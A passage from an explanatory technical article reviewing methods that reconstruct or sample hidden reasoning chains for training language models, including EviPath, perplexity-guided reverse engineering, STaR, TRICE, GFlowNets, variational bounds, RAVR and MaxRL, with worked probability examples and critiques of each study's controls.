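The lead of 14.7 points is hard to interpret because the other systems' scores come from earlier papers, which used different models and search tools. On HotpotQA, another system, Collab-RAG, had scored 53.0, almost as high as EviPath's score. On 2WikiMultihopQA, EviPath agents search a knowledge graph, a database of short facts such as "*Ek Paheli*, director, Naresh Kumar", while many of the other systems searched ordinary text. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 84.6 there, already higher than Mujica-MyGO. Much of the advantage on that dataset therefore seems to come from the setup rather than the trajectories.

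Li and colleagues ran a few older methods themselves, using GPT-4o. The best of these averaged 49.6, slightly above the best figure in the main comparison but 13.5 points behind EviPath.

The comparisons within EviPath are more informative because the setup stays the same. Training the planner matters much more than training the executor, which suggests that the untrained model could already extract a fact from a page but struggled to decide what to look for. The skill also carried over to harder questions. An agent trained only on HotpotQA, where every question needs two facts, scored 35.9 on MuSiQue, where some need four.

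The agents needed far fewer examples. On the two larger datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 20,000 examples scored within roughly one point of what it scored after training on all the examples. An agent that was memorizing facts would presumably have kept improving with more examples, so the model was probably learning a procedure.

The supporting facts also helped, though less than one might expect. When the writer had the answer but had to search for its own evidence, the average score fell from 63.1 to 59.0. Most of that drop came from MuSiQue, and the score on 2WikiMultihopQA barely changed.

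### A control that changes too much

To test whether abduction itself was responsible, Li and colleagues compared two ways of generating the trajectories. Llama 3.1-8B generated them and was also the model they fine-tuned. It had the answer and the evidence in the "abductive" version, but in the "deductive" version it had neither and tried to answer the training questions.

| Training data | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
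|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 57.6 |
| Written without answer or evidence | 39.7 | 80.3 |
| Written with both | 50.9 | 86.1 |

The abductive version outscored the control by 11.2 points on HotpotQA and 5.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA. But most of the improvement did not require working backwards, since training on the control's trajectories produced 20.2 of the 31.4 points gained on HotpotQA and 22.7 of the 28.5 gained on 2WikiMultihopQA.

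This is surprising because many of the control's trajectories must have ended in wrong answers. The untrained model got only about a fifth of HotpotQA's test questions right, and Li and colleagues do not mention discarding its failures. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to use the format properly, by writing usable queries and giving short final answers. If so, removing the wrong trajectories might have narrowed the gap further.

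The comparison with the control also cannot separate the effect of reasoning backwards from the effect of having more information, because the control's writer had neither the answer nor the evidence. Calling the control "deductive" is misleading too, because its writer had no premises except what it could recall or find.

A better control would give the writer the evidence but not the answer. The supporting facts are usually enough to work out the answer, so this writer could reason forwards from e to y, and a program could discard any trajectory that reached a wrong answer. If the resulting agent did as well as EviPath's, that would mean the evidence explained most of the performance and the abductive framing added little. If it did worse, that would mean knowing the answer helps a writer to plan. The published comparisons don't establish which is true.

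### Hindsight in the planner's thoughts

Li and colleagues criticize earlier synthetic chains for being "post-hoc explanations of predefined answers" instead of a genuine process of solving the problem. But their own writer has the answer and all the supporting evidence whenever it writes a planner's thought, so those thoughts are also post-hoc by the definitions used here. EviPath does change the form of the thoughts, since each query comes before its result and the trained agent can carry out the same actions in a real search.

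That form still leaves some signs of hindsight. Someone who had read only the *Alien* question would probably plan two searches, one for the director and one for the director's country of birth. The third sub-question, about which country the birthplace is in, makes sense only after a search has returned a town. A writer who can see the evidence already knows the search will return "South Shields" and can include the extra step in the original plan. This does little harm here, because an agent that asks for the town first will still find the country.

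Errors in the evidence are a more serious problem. In one worked example from Li and colleagues' instructions to the writer, the question is whether *Ek Paheli* or *When Father Was Away on Business* has the director who was born earlier. The evidence names Naresh Kumar as the director of *Ek Paheli*, then gives a 1928 date of birth for "Naresh Kumar (tennis)", who appears to be a tennis player with the same name. The answer, *Ek Paheli*, is probably right anyway, since the film came out when the other director, Emir Kusturica, was a teenager. But a chain that relies on the tennis player's date of birth is spurious. EviPath would not catch the mistake, because it checks only whether a fact resembles the answer to a sub-question.

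The simulated searches also always have the right facts available, so the agent gets little practice in recovering from a failed search. Li and colleagues found that real searches returned incomplete results for 978 of the 7,405 HotpotQA questions used for testing. The agent still answered 291 of these (29.8%) correctly, sometimes by rewording the query and sometimes by guessing from memory. Li and colleagues regard this as strong robustness, but when the agent guesses correctly from memory, its searches do not support its answer.

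### Searching for a chain that predicts a text

EviPath relies on short answers and marked evidence. Story writing has neither, because a prompt can lead to many good stories and no list of facts determines which one to write. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a reasoning chain that makes an existing text easier for a language model to predict.

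They measured this with *perplexity*, which is higher the more a text surprises the model. For a text y of n tokens, written for a prompt x after a reasoning chain z,

PPL(y | x, z) = p(y | x, z)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. If a better plan raises the probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity falls to about 2.5. The aim is to find the chain with the lowest perplexity:

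z* = the z that minimizes PPL(y | x, z)

Nobody can try every possible chain, so Wang and colleagues improve one a piece at a time:

1. A language model sees the prompt and the finished text, and writes a complete first version of the thinking behind it.
2. The model takes one segment of this chain and writes several alternatives, again with the finished text in view.
3. A program inserts each alternative into the chain and calculates the perplexity of the text.
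4. The program keeps whichever version gives the lowest perplexity, including the original segment, so a replacement can never make the score worse.
5. The process moves to another segment, and stops when the perplexity is low enough or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

This resembles Bayes's theorem without the prior, which is the probability that anyone would think of z after seeing only the prompt. Because the search maximizes only the likelihood, p(y | x, z), the best chain would be one that simply contains the whole text, which would make the text almost perfectly predictable. Pedro the sailor could similarly explain the missing race by assuming that there was no race.

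To prevent copying, Wang and colleagues instructed the model to promise that it would not copy the solution. But they also asked it to end the chain with an outline or draft of the text. A detailed draft is bound to lower the perplexity, and the chains grew longer as the search went on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from details of the finished text leaking into the plan rather than from better planning.

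The instructions also make the reasoning look as if it came before the text. The model is told not to use the past tense, because the thinking is supposed to happen before the writing, and to include phrases such as "Hmm, maybe" and "Wait, that's a bit". It already had the finished text when it wrote these hesitations, so they do not record a change of mind. For some texts, the prompt was reconstructed too. Wang and colleagues took classic books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and had GPT-4o invent a request that each book's opening might have answered.

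### What the writing model learned

The search produced 20,000 chains for 16,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues mixed these with existing chains about mathematics, science and programming, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepWriter-8B, on the mixture. Other language models then graded its writing. The table shows average scores across the six fields of the WritingBench test.

| Model or training data | Average score |
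|---|---|
| Existing chains only | 62.7 |
| With the new texts and first-version chains | 68.0 |
| With the new texts and refined chains (DeepWriter-8B) | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.7, for comparison | 78.7 |

Refining the chains added nearly 4 points while the texts stayed the same, which is good evidence that the search helped. The cause of the larger gain, from 62.7 to 71.8, is less clear. As with EviPath, the control removed two things at once, in this case the new chains and the texts that went with them, many of them by skilled human writers. Training on those texts without any chains would show how much the model learned from the reasoning and how much from the examples of good writing.

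When Wang and colleagues left the invented hesitations out of the instructions, the score for literature and the arts fell from 70.6 to 62.0, although the scores in most other fields changed much less. A model can evidently benefit from training on self-criticism even when it is staged. All the judges were language models, so it is uncertain whether human readers would notice the same improvement.

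Low perplexity doesn't show how the author worked, either. A novelist may have begun with a character, an overheard remark or a deadline, but the search would favor reasoning that mentions these only if mentioning them made the words easier to predict.

### Reconstructing how software was written

A finished computer program also doesn't show most of the work that went into it. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of search to about 300,000 software projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to recover the missing planning, reasoning and debugging.

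A language model receives a whole project and acts out its development. It plays a main agent, which writes a description of the project and decides the order in which to create the files, and a series of sub-agents, which write one file each. In a small example where the project is a calculator, the main agent has one sub-agent create a file of arithmetic operations. Another sub-agent then reads that file before writing the main program, which uses it.

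To keep the simulation accurate, Zeng and colleagues give the model a map of the project's files and how they depend on each other. Whenever a simulated agent reads or writes a file, they replace the invented content with the real code. Only the agent's thoughts and the choice and order of its actions remain guesses. They then refine the thoughts, keeping a new version if it lowers the perplexity of the real code, which means the code is easier to predict.

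Because of this substitution, every file appears in its final form as soon as an agent writes it. The trajectories can therefore hardly include the failed attempts and repairs that are part of real programming and that Zeng and colleagues set out to restore. The reconstruction resembles a published proof, with each part already finished and presented in a convenient order.

Software is also unusual in that some of the actual history often survives. Programmers commonly use tools that save each set of changes with a short note about its purpose. These records omit most of the thinking, but they show which files came first and which needed fixing later. Comparing the reconstructed trajectories with these records would test them directly, at least on the order of events.

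Using the same number of tokens each time, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B further on three versions of the data: the raw code, the reconstructed trajectories, and the trajectories with refined thoughts.

| Test | Raw code | Trajectories | Refined trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
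| APTBench (skills for software and research agents) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| GSM-8k (school mathematics) | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| Ruler, 64,000 tokens (finding details in long texts) | 61.0 | 58.1 | 61.8 |

The gains are small and uneven. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 34.8% to 37.2% means the model solved 61 instead of 57, and refining the thoughts accounted for only one of the four additional solutions. Refinement reliably lowered the perplexity of the code but helped on some tests and hurt on others, so a chain that makes its target easier to predict is evidently not always better to learn from.

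The comparison favors raw code in one way, because trajectories are about two and a half times as long as the code they explain and so cover fewer projects in the same number of tokens. The trajectories still mostly matched or slightly beat the raw code, which suggests that the added reasoning was worth roughly the space it took up.

### Premises missing from the search results

EviPath assumes that the supporting facts are complete, but real searches often miss one. *Abductive Inference in Retrieval‑Augmented Language Models* (2025) proposes a method in which a model detects that the evidence is insufficient, generates a premise that would fill the gap, and validates the premise before answering the question.

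Suppose a search about *Alien* returns every fact needed except the location of South Shields. The model should identify the gap and propose that the town is in England. Validation then means checking both whether this premise is plausible and whether the conclusion follows once it is added.

The second check is weaker here than it would be for someone building training data. A person who already knows that the answer is "England" can reject the premise that South Shields is in Scotland because it leads to the wrong country. A model still looking for the answer can only reject that premise as implausible, because the premise also completes the argument, with the answer "Scotland". If the same model both proposes the premise and judges its plausibility, a false belief about geography could pass both stages. Another search, for the location of South Shields, would be a better test, and if it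 succeeded the model would no longer need to guess.

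## Treating the unseen steps as a hidden variable

EviPath writes one trajectory for each question, and the perplexity search looks for the single chain that best predicts a text. Other methods instead treat the missing chain z as a latent variable, a quantity that is part of the statistical model but is not observed in the data, and assign a probability to every chain the language model could write.

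### The sum over chains

A language model that reasons before it answers first writes a chain z and then an answer y. It reaches y by way of a particular chain with probability p(z | x) × p(y | x, z). Adding these products over all possible chains gives the probability that it reaches y at all:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Most of the methods below train on questions and answers alone. Where evidence e is available, it joins x in every term.

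Suppose a model can write only three chains for the question about *Alien*. The valid one uses Ridley Scott's birthplace, and the spurious one uses the filming location. In the wrong one, the model infers that the director must be American because *Alien* was an American production. After the wrong chain, the model usually answers "the United States", but one time in ten it answers "England" anyway.

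| Chain | Question-only probability p(z \| x) | Probability of "England" p(y \| x, z) | Product | Answer-conditioned probability p(z \| x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Spurious | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.50 | 1 |

The products add up to 0.50, so the model answers "England" half the time. Dividing each product by 0.50, as Bayes's theorem requires, gives the last column. If we could draw chains from that column instead of the first, the average probability of the right answer would rise from 0.50 to

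0.36 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.82

The wrong chain loses most of its probability, but the probabilities of the valid and spurious chains stay in a ratio of 2 to 3. These two chains make "England" equally probable, so learning the answer multiplies the probability of each by 1.8.

Repeating the procedure does not help. If we train the model until its question-only distribution matches the last column, and repeat this many times, the wrong chain disappears and the other two settle at 40% and 60%. The model then answers "England" 90% of the time, and most of its right answers rely on where the crew shot the film.

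### From the sum to a training signal

Training on known answers means adjusting the model's parameters to raise log p(y | x). The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of adjustment that raises it fastest. We can find it in three steps:

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z ∇p(z, y | x) / p(y | x)

= Σ_z [p(z, y | x) / p(y | x)] ∇ log p(z, y | x)

= Σ_z p(z | x, y) ∇ log p(z, y | x)

The first line uses the rule that the derivative of log u is the derivative of u divided by u. The second line applies the same rule in reverse to each chain, and the third uses Bayes's theorem.

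The term ∇ log p(z, y | x) is the adjustment that ordinary fine-tuning would make if the chain z and the answer y were a training example. The result is an average of these adjustments, weighted by the answer-conditioned distribution. In the *Alien* example, the weights are 0.36 for the valid chain, 0.54 for the spurious one and 0.10 for the wrong one.

So a program that could sample chains from p(z | x, y) could learn from answers that come without reasoning, by fine-tuning on the chains it sampled. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization. It alternates between an expectation step, which infers the hidden variable using the current model, and a maximization step, which updates the model as if the inferred values had been observed. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the training of reasoning models in these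 terms.

Drawing chains from p(z | x, y) is hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible chains of 100 tokens, so no program can add up the products. A language model also generates text from left to right, so each candidate token would have to be weighted by how likely its possible continuations are to end in y.

The obvious shortcut is to put the answer in the prompt and ask the model for a chain. The chains then come from a different distribution, usually written q(z | x, y). The exact answer-conditioned distribution only reweights chains the model might have written from the question alone, while a model prompted with the answer may write chains it would almost never have produced otherwise. Some of these may be good chains that were missing from the model's own attempts, but others may make sense only to someone who knows the answer.

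### Answer hints

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this shortcut for the questions a model got wrong. Their method, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", starts with a few worked examples and a large set of questions with answers:

1. The model attempts every question, writing a chain and then an answer.
2. A program keeps the chains that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program marks the right answer in the prompt and the model tries again. The program keeps the new chain if it ends in that answer.
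4. The program removes the hints and fine-tunes the original model on all the chains it kept.
5. The improved model starts again from step 1.

Without step 3, the model would learn nothing from questions it could not already answer. Removing the hints matters because the finished model will have to work without them.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. One round with hints also raised GPT-J's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers from under 1% to 32%.

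Hints raised accuracy only slightly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 10.1% to 10.7%. They added only 0.5% of the training problems to the training set. GPT-J evidently could not work out most of these problems even when given the answer.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried to get more chains by simply making the model's sampling more random and keeping every chain that reached the right answer. This made the final models worse, because more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. In the addition exercise, the written working eventually became meaningless. CommonsenseQA is also vulnerable to this problem, since each question has five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, and the filter in step 2 keeps lucky chains along with sound ones.

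### Keeping one good chain per question

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, tried to sample from the answer-conditioned distribution itself. Their method, TRICE, assumes that a finished chain determines the answer, so p(y | x, z) is either 0 or 1. The answer-conditioned distribution is then the question-only distribution restricted to chains that reach the correct answer.

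TRICE stores one chain of reasoning for each question. The model writes the first chain with the answer as a hint. In each round, the model writes a new chain from the question alone. If the new chain reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored one. TRICE then trains the model on the stored chains, leaving out any question for which it has not yet found a chain that reaches the right answer.

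This is a simple case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution by repeatedly making random changes to a current sample. Each accepted chain is an exact draw from the current model's successful chains. A stored chain may be out of date because the model has changed since writing it. If the model gets a question right once in 20 attempts, it replaces the stored chain for that question about every 20 rounds.

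A refinement also lets the model learn from failures. If the model is right 90% of the time, a new correct chain has a weight of 0.1. After a failure, the program trains the model towards the stored chain with full weight and away from the failed one with a weight of 0.9. Late in training, most of the signal therefore comes from mistakes. The refinement makes individual adjustments vary less without changing their average.

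Phan and colleagues used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and trained only a sequence of numbers placed before each question. The table shows accuracy when the model always output its most probable next token.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard (27 varied tasks) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Human-written chains | not reported | 58.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
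| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

Rejection sampling is the simplest method. The model writes several chains for each question, here four, and learns from those that reach the right answer, with no memory and no hints. It beat TRICE on GSM8K, although Phan and colleagues write in their discussion that TRICE outperformed it on both sets of tasks. TRICE scored 77.7, almost level with rejection sampling, when its starting prompt contained human-written chains. The memory seems to have helped more on BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had only 150 training questions, than on GSM8K, which had 7,473.

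Both methods beat training on human-written chains by a wide margin on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues suggest that much of what a model learns by imitating human chains is style, because specifying an argument's wording takes far more information than specifying its logic.

They also considered training a separate writer that sees the answer. It sometimes learned to write empty reasoning chains, and at other times attached the right answer to unrelated reasoning.

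### Writing chains in proportion

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, trained a language model to do the sampling. "Amortizing" means doing a hard calculation once, during training, so that the model can later produce samples by generating text as usual.

Sampling chains from p(z | x, y) is hard, but a given chain is easy to score by computing p(z | x) × p(y | x, z). Hu and colleagues used this product as a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would look for the chain with the highest reward, which in the *Alien* example is the spurious one, at 0.27. They instead used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each chain in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0.18, 0.27 and 0.05, it would write the three chains 36%, 54% and 10% of the time. It is no better at telling valid chains from spurious ones,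 but it still produces the valid chain some of the time.

The program can train the model towards these proportions without computing the impossible sum, by comparing a chain that stops at one point with a longer version that continues. If the longer version has three times the reward, the model should be three times as likely to write it. The training loss is the squared logarithm of any mismatch, added up over pairs of stopping points.

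In one test, GPT-J solved addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. The training data contained 50 problems with worked solutions and 1,000 with answers only, and each problem had three or four numbers. PPO, in the table below, is a standard reinforcement learning method that maximizes reward.

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
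|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because it can only learn from examples that include the steps. PPO does not need such examples, but it found sequences that scored highly without being valid instructions to the calculator, because GPT-J's scores did not reliably separate good chains from bad ones. Hu and colleagues argue that spreading probability over many chains protects against such errors in the reward.

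Another task was to decide whether sentences from film reviews were subjective. With ten labeled examples, the GFlowNet scored 71.4% and fine-tuning on the labels alone scored 64.3%. Adding a maximization step, in which the model also learned from the sampled chains, raised the GFlowNet's score to 75.2%. With 50 examples, fine-tuning on the labels alone scored 89.7%, slightly better than the GFlowNet's 87.7%.

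### A lower bound on the answer's probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, returned to the idea of a separate writer that sees the answer. Variational methods replace a distribution that is hard to sample with a trainable one, here q(z | x, y), and measure how much the replacement costs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions a and b is

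KL(a ‖ b) = Σ_z a(z) log [a(z) / b(z)]

It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For any writer q,

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x))

where E_q means the average over chains drawn from q. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound. Its first term favors chains that make the answer probable. The second subtracts a penalty for writing chains that the model would be unlikely to write from the question alone. The perplexity search described earlier had nothing like this penalty, so it had to discourage copying by instruction.

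In the *Alien* example, log p(y | x) is log 0.5, or −0.693 in natural logarithms. We can compute the bound for two writers.

| Writer q | Average log probability of "England" | KL from the question-only distribution | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only distribution | −1.204 | 0 | −1.204 |
| Answer-conditioned distribution | −0.325 | 0.368 | −0.693 |

The bound falls below the true value by KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x, y)), which is zero only when q is the exact answer-conditioned distribution p(z | x, y). Raising the bound by improving q therefore brings q closer to that distribution.

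KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose q writes only the spurious chain. The *reverse* divergence, KL(q ‖ p(z | x, y)), is log(1 / 0.54), or about 0.62, because it averages only over the chains q writes. The *forward* divergence, KL(p(z | x, y) ‖ q), is infinite, because q never writes a valid chain that should appear 36% of the time. Training with the reverse direction can therefore leave q stuck on a few chains.

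Raising the lower bound minimizes the reverse divergence. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, the writer behaved unexpectedly, and they trained it with the forward divergence instead. The question-only model writes several chains, and a program estimates how often each leads to a right answer. The writer, given the answer as a hint, then learns to reproduce the successful chains. In the *Alien* example, any sampled valid or spurious chain would have nine times the weight of a wrong one.

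The trained writer then produces chains for the final model to learn from. Each has a weight proportional to

[p(z | x) / q(z | x, y)] × p(y | x, z)

A chain therefore counts for more if it would have come naturally to someone who had seen only the question and also leads to the right answer. The first factor is a product over all the tokens in the chain, so small differences per token compound in long chains. If each token is 1% less probable without the answer, the factor is 0.37 for 100 tokens and about 0.00004 for 1,000. The same effect helps explain the empty chains in Phan and colleagues' experiments. Zhou and colleagues replace the factor with its average per token, which is 0.99 for both chains here. This makes the weights less accurate in theory but much more stable.

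Their data paired 16,710 mathematics and programming problems with long reasoning chains written by stronger models, rather than with answers alone. They trained both the initial model and the hinted writer on this data. For the main results, they trained the final model on the original chains plus the best of eight new ones for each problem. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model.

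| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4 |
| Original chains | 51.4 |
| Original chains and new ones written without the answer | 48.2 |
| Original chains and new ones written with the answer | 55.7 |

Removing the answer hint lowered the score by 7.5 points, and the model did worse than it would have without the extra chains. This is better evidence that the answer helps than EviPath's comparison, whose control also lacked the supporting facts. Here the initial model, which had learned from the same problems without hints, simply replaced the hinted writer. But most of the improvement over the untrained model came from stronger models' chains. The method's advantage over using those chains alone was also smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points compared with 4.4.

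### Why this is the answer

In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a single model both to reason from the question and to explain a known answer, with a different prompt for each. They were inspired by research on human learning, which they take to show that people often find it easier to explain a given answer than to work one out.

They also proved that knowing the answer helps, in the following sense. Let s(z) = p(y | x, z) be the usefulness of a chain, and let μ be its average over the question-only distribution. Under the answer-conditioned distribution, each chain's probability is multiplied by s(z) / μ, so the average usefulness becomes

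Σ_z p(z | x) s(z)² / μ = μ + Var(s) / μ

Var(s) is the variance of s, the average squared distance from μ. It cannot be negative, so knowing the answer never lowers the average usefulness. In the *Alien* example, μ is 0.5 and every chain's usefulness is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.16 and the new average is 0.5 + 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.82, as before. If all the chains were equally useful, the variance would be 0 and knowing the answer would not change the average.

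Lin and colleagues conclude that conditioning on the answer makes sound reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely, but the proof supports a narrower claim, because s(z) measures only how likely the answer is given the chain. The probability of the spurious chain rises from 0.30 to 0.54 even though its reasoning is flawed. The proof also concerns the exact answer-conditioned distribution, which RAVR only approximates, using a prompt that tells the model to use the answer without revealing that it was given one.

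An experiment by Lin and colleagues gives more direct support. They took 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had failed to answer in eight attempts, and supplied the answers. For more than half of the questions, the model then wrote an explanation that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of signs that the model had known the answer. One question asked which of ten renewable energy sources runs closest to its full capacity. On its own, the model chose hydroelectric power, assuming that the water always flows. When told that the answer was geothermal energy, it noted that hydroelectric output varies with place and season.

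The model may have been able to answer some of these questions without seeing the answer. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Giving the model more attempts without the answer would have shown how much seeing the answer helped.

In training, a chain written with the answer earns a reward only if it beats the model's usual performance:

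R(z) = max(0, log p(y | x, z) − average of log p(y | x, z′) over question-only chains z′)

In the *Alien* example, the average is −1.204. The valid and spurious chains each receive a reward of 1.10, and the wrong chain receives zero. A KL term, weighted by the same reward, pulls the question-only distribution towards the rewarded chains. The model also continues to train on questions given without their answers, since it won't have the answers later.

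The table shows averages over six tests after training Qwen3-1.7B on either general or mathematical questions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that filters its training questions. VeriFree and RLPR reward a chain for making the known answer probable, without ever showing the answer to the model that writes the chain.

| Method | General training questions | Mathematical training questions |
|---|---|---|
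| No further training | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 43.5 | 43.3 |
| DAPO | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| VeriFree | 40.7 | 41.6 |
| RLPR | 41.9 | 42.0 |
| RAVR | 44.8 | 45.0 |

RAVR had the best average in both cases, but its lead over the best alternative was about one point, and it did not score highest on every test. After general training, it scored 40.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with DAPO's 35.4. On AMC23, a mathematics competition, GRPO scored 64.5 and RAVR 62.0. RAVR's lead of about 3 points over VeriFree and RLPR is better evidence about the value of seeing the answer, since all three reward the answer's probability, although RAVR also differs from them in other ways.

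### What a right-or-wrong reward does

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody shows the model the answer while it is writing. But the average reward is p(y | x), with y standing for any correct answer, and its gradient is

∇p(y | x) = p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x)

The last factor is the average over the answer-conditioned distribution derived earlier. Zhou and colleagues showed that, with respect to the chain, each update moves the model in the direction that reduces the forward KL divergence from the answer-conditioned distribution to the question-only one. Outcome supervision therefore has the same target as the methods that show a model the answer, but it requires the model to find good chains by trial and error.

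The extra factor p(y | x), written P below, is the chance that the model answers a question correctly, so questions count more when the model is more likely to get them right. A question with P = 50% has 50 times the weight of one with P = 1%. In GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, the weight is √(P / (1 − P)), and the ratio falls to about 10. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a bias towards easier questions. Phan and colleagues had earlier given the same explanation for why STaR tends to stop making progress on hard questions. By the end of training, STaR could produce a successful chain for only 80% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 99% for TRICE.

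The bias does not extend to the very easiest questions. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures the weights differently. It takes the average adjustment that would make successful chains more probable, subtracts the corresponding average for failed chains, and determines how strongly each method applies the difference. This gives the following weights.

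| Chance of a right answer (P) | Log-likelihood, 1 − P | Right-or-wrong reward, P(1 − P) | GRPO, √(P(1 − P)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The two accounts are consistent. When a model nearly always answers correctly, its question-only and answer-conditioned distributions are almost the same, so a large weight multiplies a very small difference. Questions of medium difficulty contribute the most under both kinds of reinforcement learning.

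*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) similarly concludes that GRPO and rejection sampling both maximize a rescaled probability of a correct answer. The rescaling affects how much weight a method gives each question relative to the others, but none of these methods rewards a valid chain more than a spurious one that reaches the correct answer equally often.

In practice, training may even favor the spurious chain over the valid one. In the simplest model of the *Alien* example, each chain has one adjustable score, and a higher score makes the chain more probable. The gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to each score is the chain's probability given the question and answer minus its probability given the question alone. This is +0.24 for the spurious chain, +0.16 for the valid one and −0.40 for the wrong one. A small gradient step therefore raises the spurious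 chain's score more than the valid one's, because the model was already more likely to write the spurious chain.

### Giving hard questions more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to remove the factor p(y | x) by maximizing the logarithm of the success probability, while still learning from right-or-wrong rewards. The method, MaxRL, uses the fact that

∇ log P = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

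where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − P)^k. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. Adding later terms gives credit for chains that would rescue a question on which most attempts fail.

For a question with P = 1%, the first ten terms make the gradient about 9.6 times as large as the first term alone, and the full series makes it 100 times as large. For a question with P = 50%, the full series only doubles it, and ten terms nearly do the same. The later terms therefore matter mainly for hard questions, and MaxRL can include more of them as it draws more samples. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same result as a factor of 1/P, which gives more weight to questions on which success is rare.

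Giving rare successes a larger weight does not help when every sampled chain fails, because a right-or-wrong reward then leaves the model nothing to learn from. Answer hints still have an advantage in that case. The larger weight can also reinforce bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice question that the model does not understand, the rare successes are likely to be lucky guesses, and MaxRL would teach the model to imitate the reasoning that came before them.

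### Chains without words

Several methods from 2026 keep the sum over chains but drop the requirement that a chain be readable. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) trains a model to reason in a short string of reserved tokens that have no meaning at first. In training, the model is given a written chain, followed by the reserved tokens and then the answer. It cannot see the written chain while producing the answer, so the tokens must come to carry whatever is useful in the chain. The model later learns to produce the tokens from the question alone. It used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than ordinary chains of thought, with comparable results. The method still needs written chains to get started, so it cannot learn from answers alone.

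Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, apply Hu and colleagues' approach to chains made of the model's internal numbers. Their GFlowNet samples each chain in proportion to

answer quality × e^(−λ × length)

so among chains that lead to equally good answers, shorter ones are more probable. A larger λ strengthens the preference. Compared with strong earlier methods of the same kind, theirs raised accuracy by 9.5% and shortened the chains by 27.2% on average. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) also uses internal states, but follows the variational approach. During training, it draws the sequence of states from a distribution that has access to both the question and the answer.

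These chains save computation, but nobody can read them to see whether the model went through Scott's birthplace or the film studio. A training set of such chains would also do little to help a person understand why the answer was "England".

A hidden variable may also have no effect on the answer. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) treated the general strategy a model chooses when solving a problem as the hidden variable, and tried to recover it. Standard variational training reproduced the model's responses but left the variable unused. The equation at the start of this section allows this. If p(y | x, z) is the same for every z, then z has no influence on the answer, but the sum still gives the right p(y | x).

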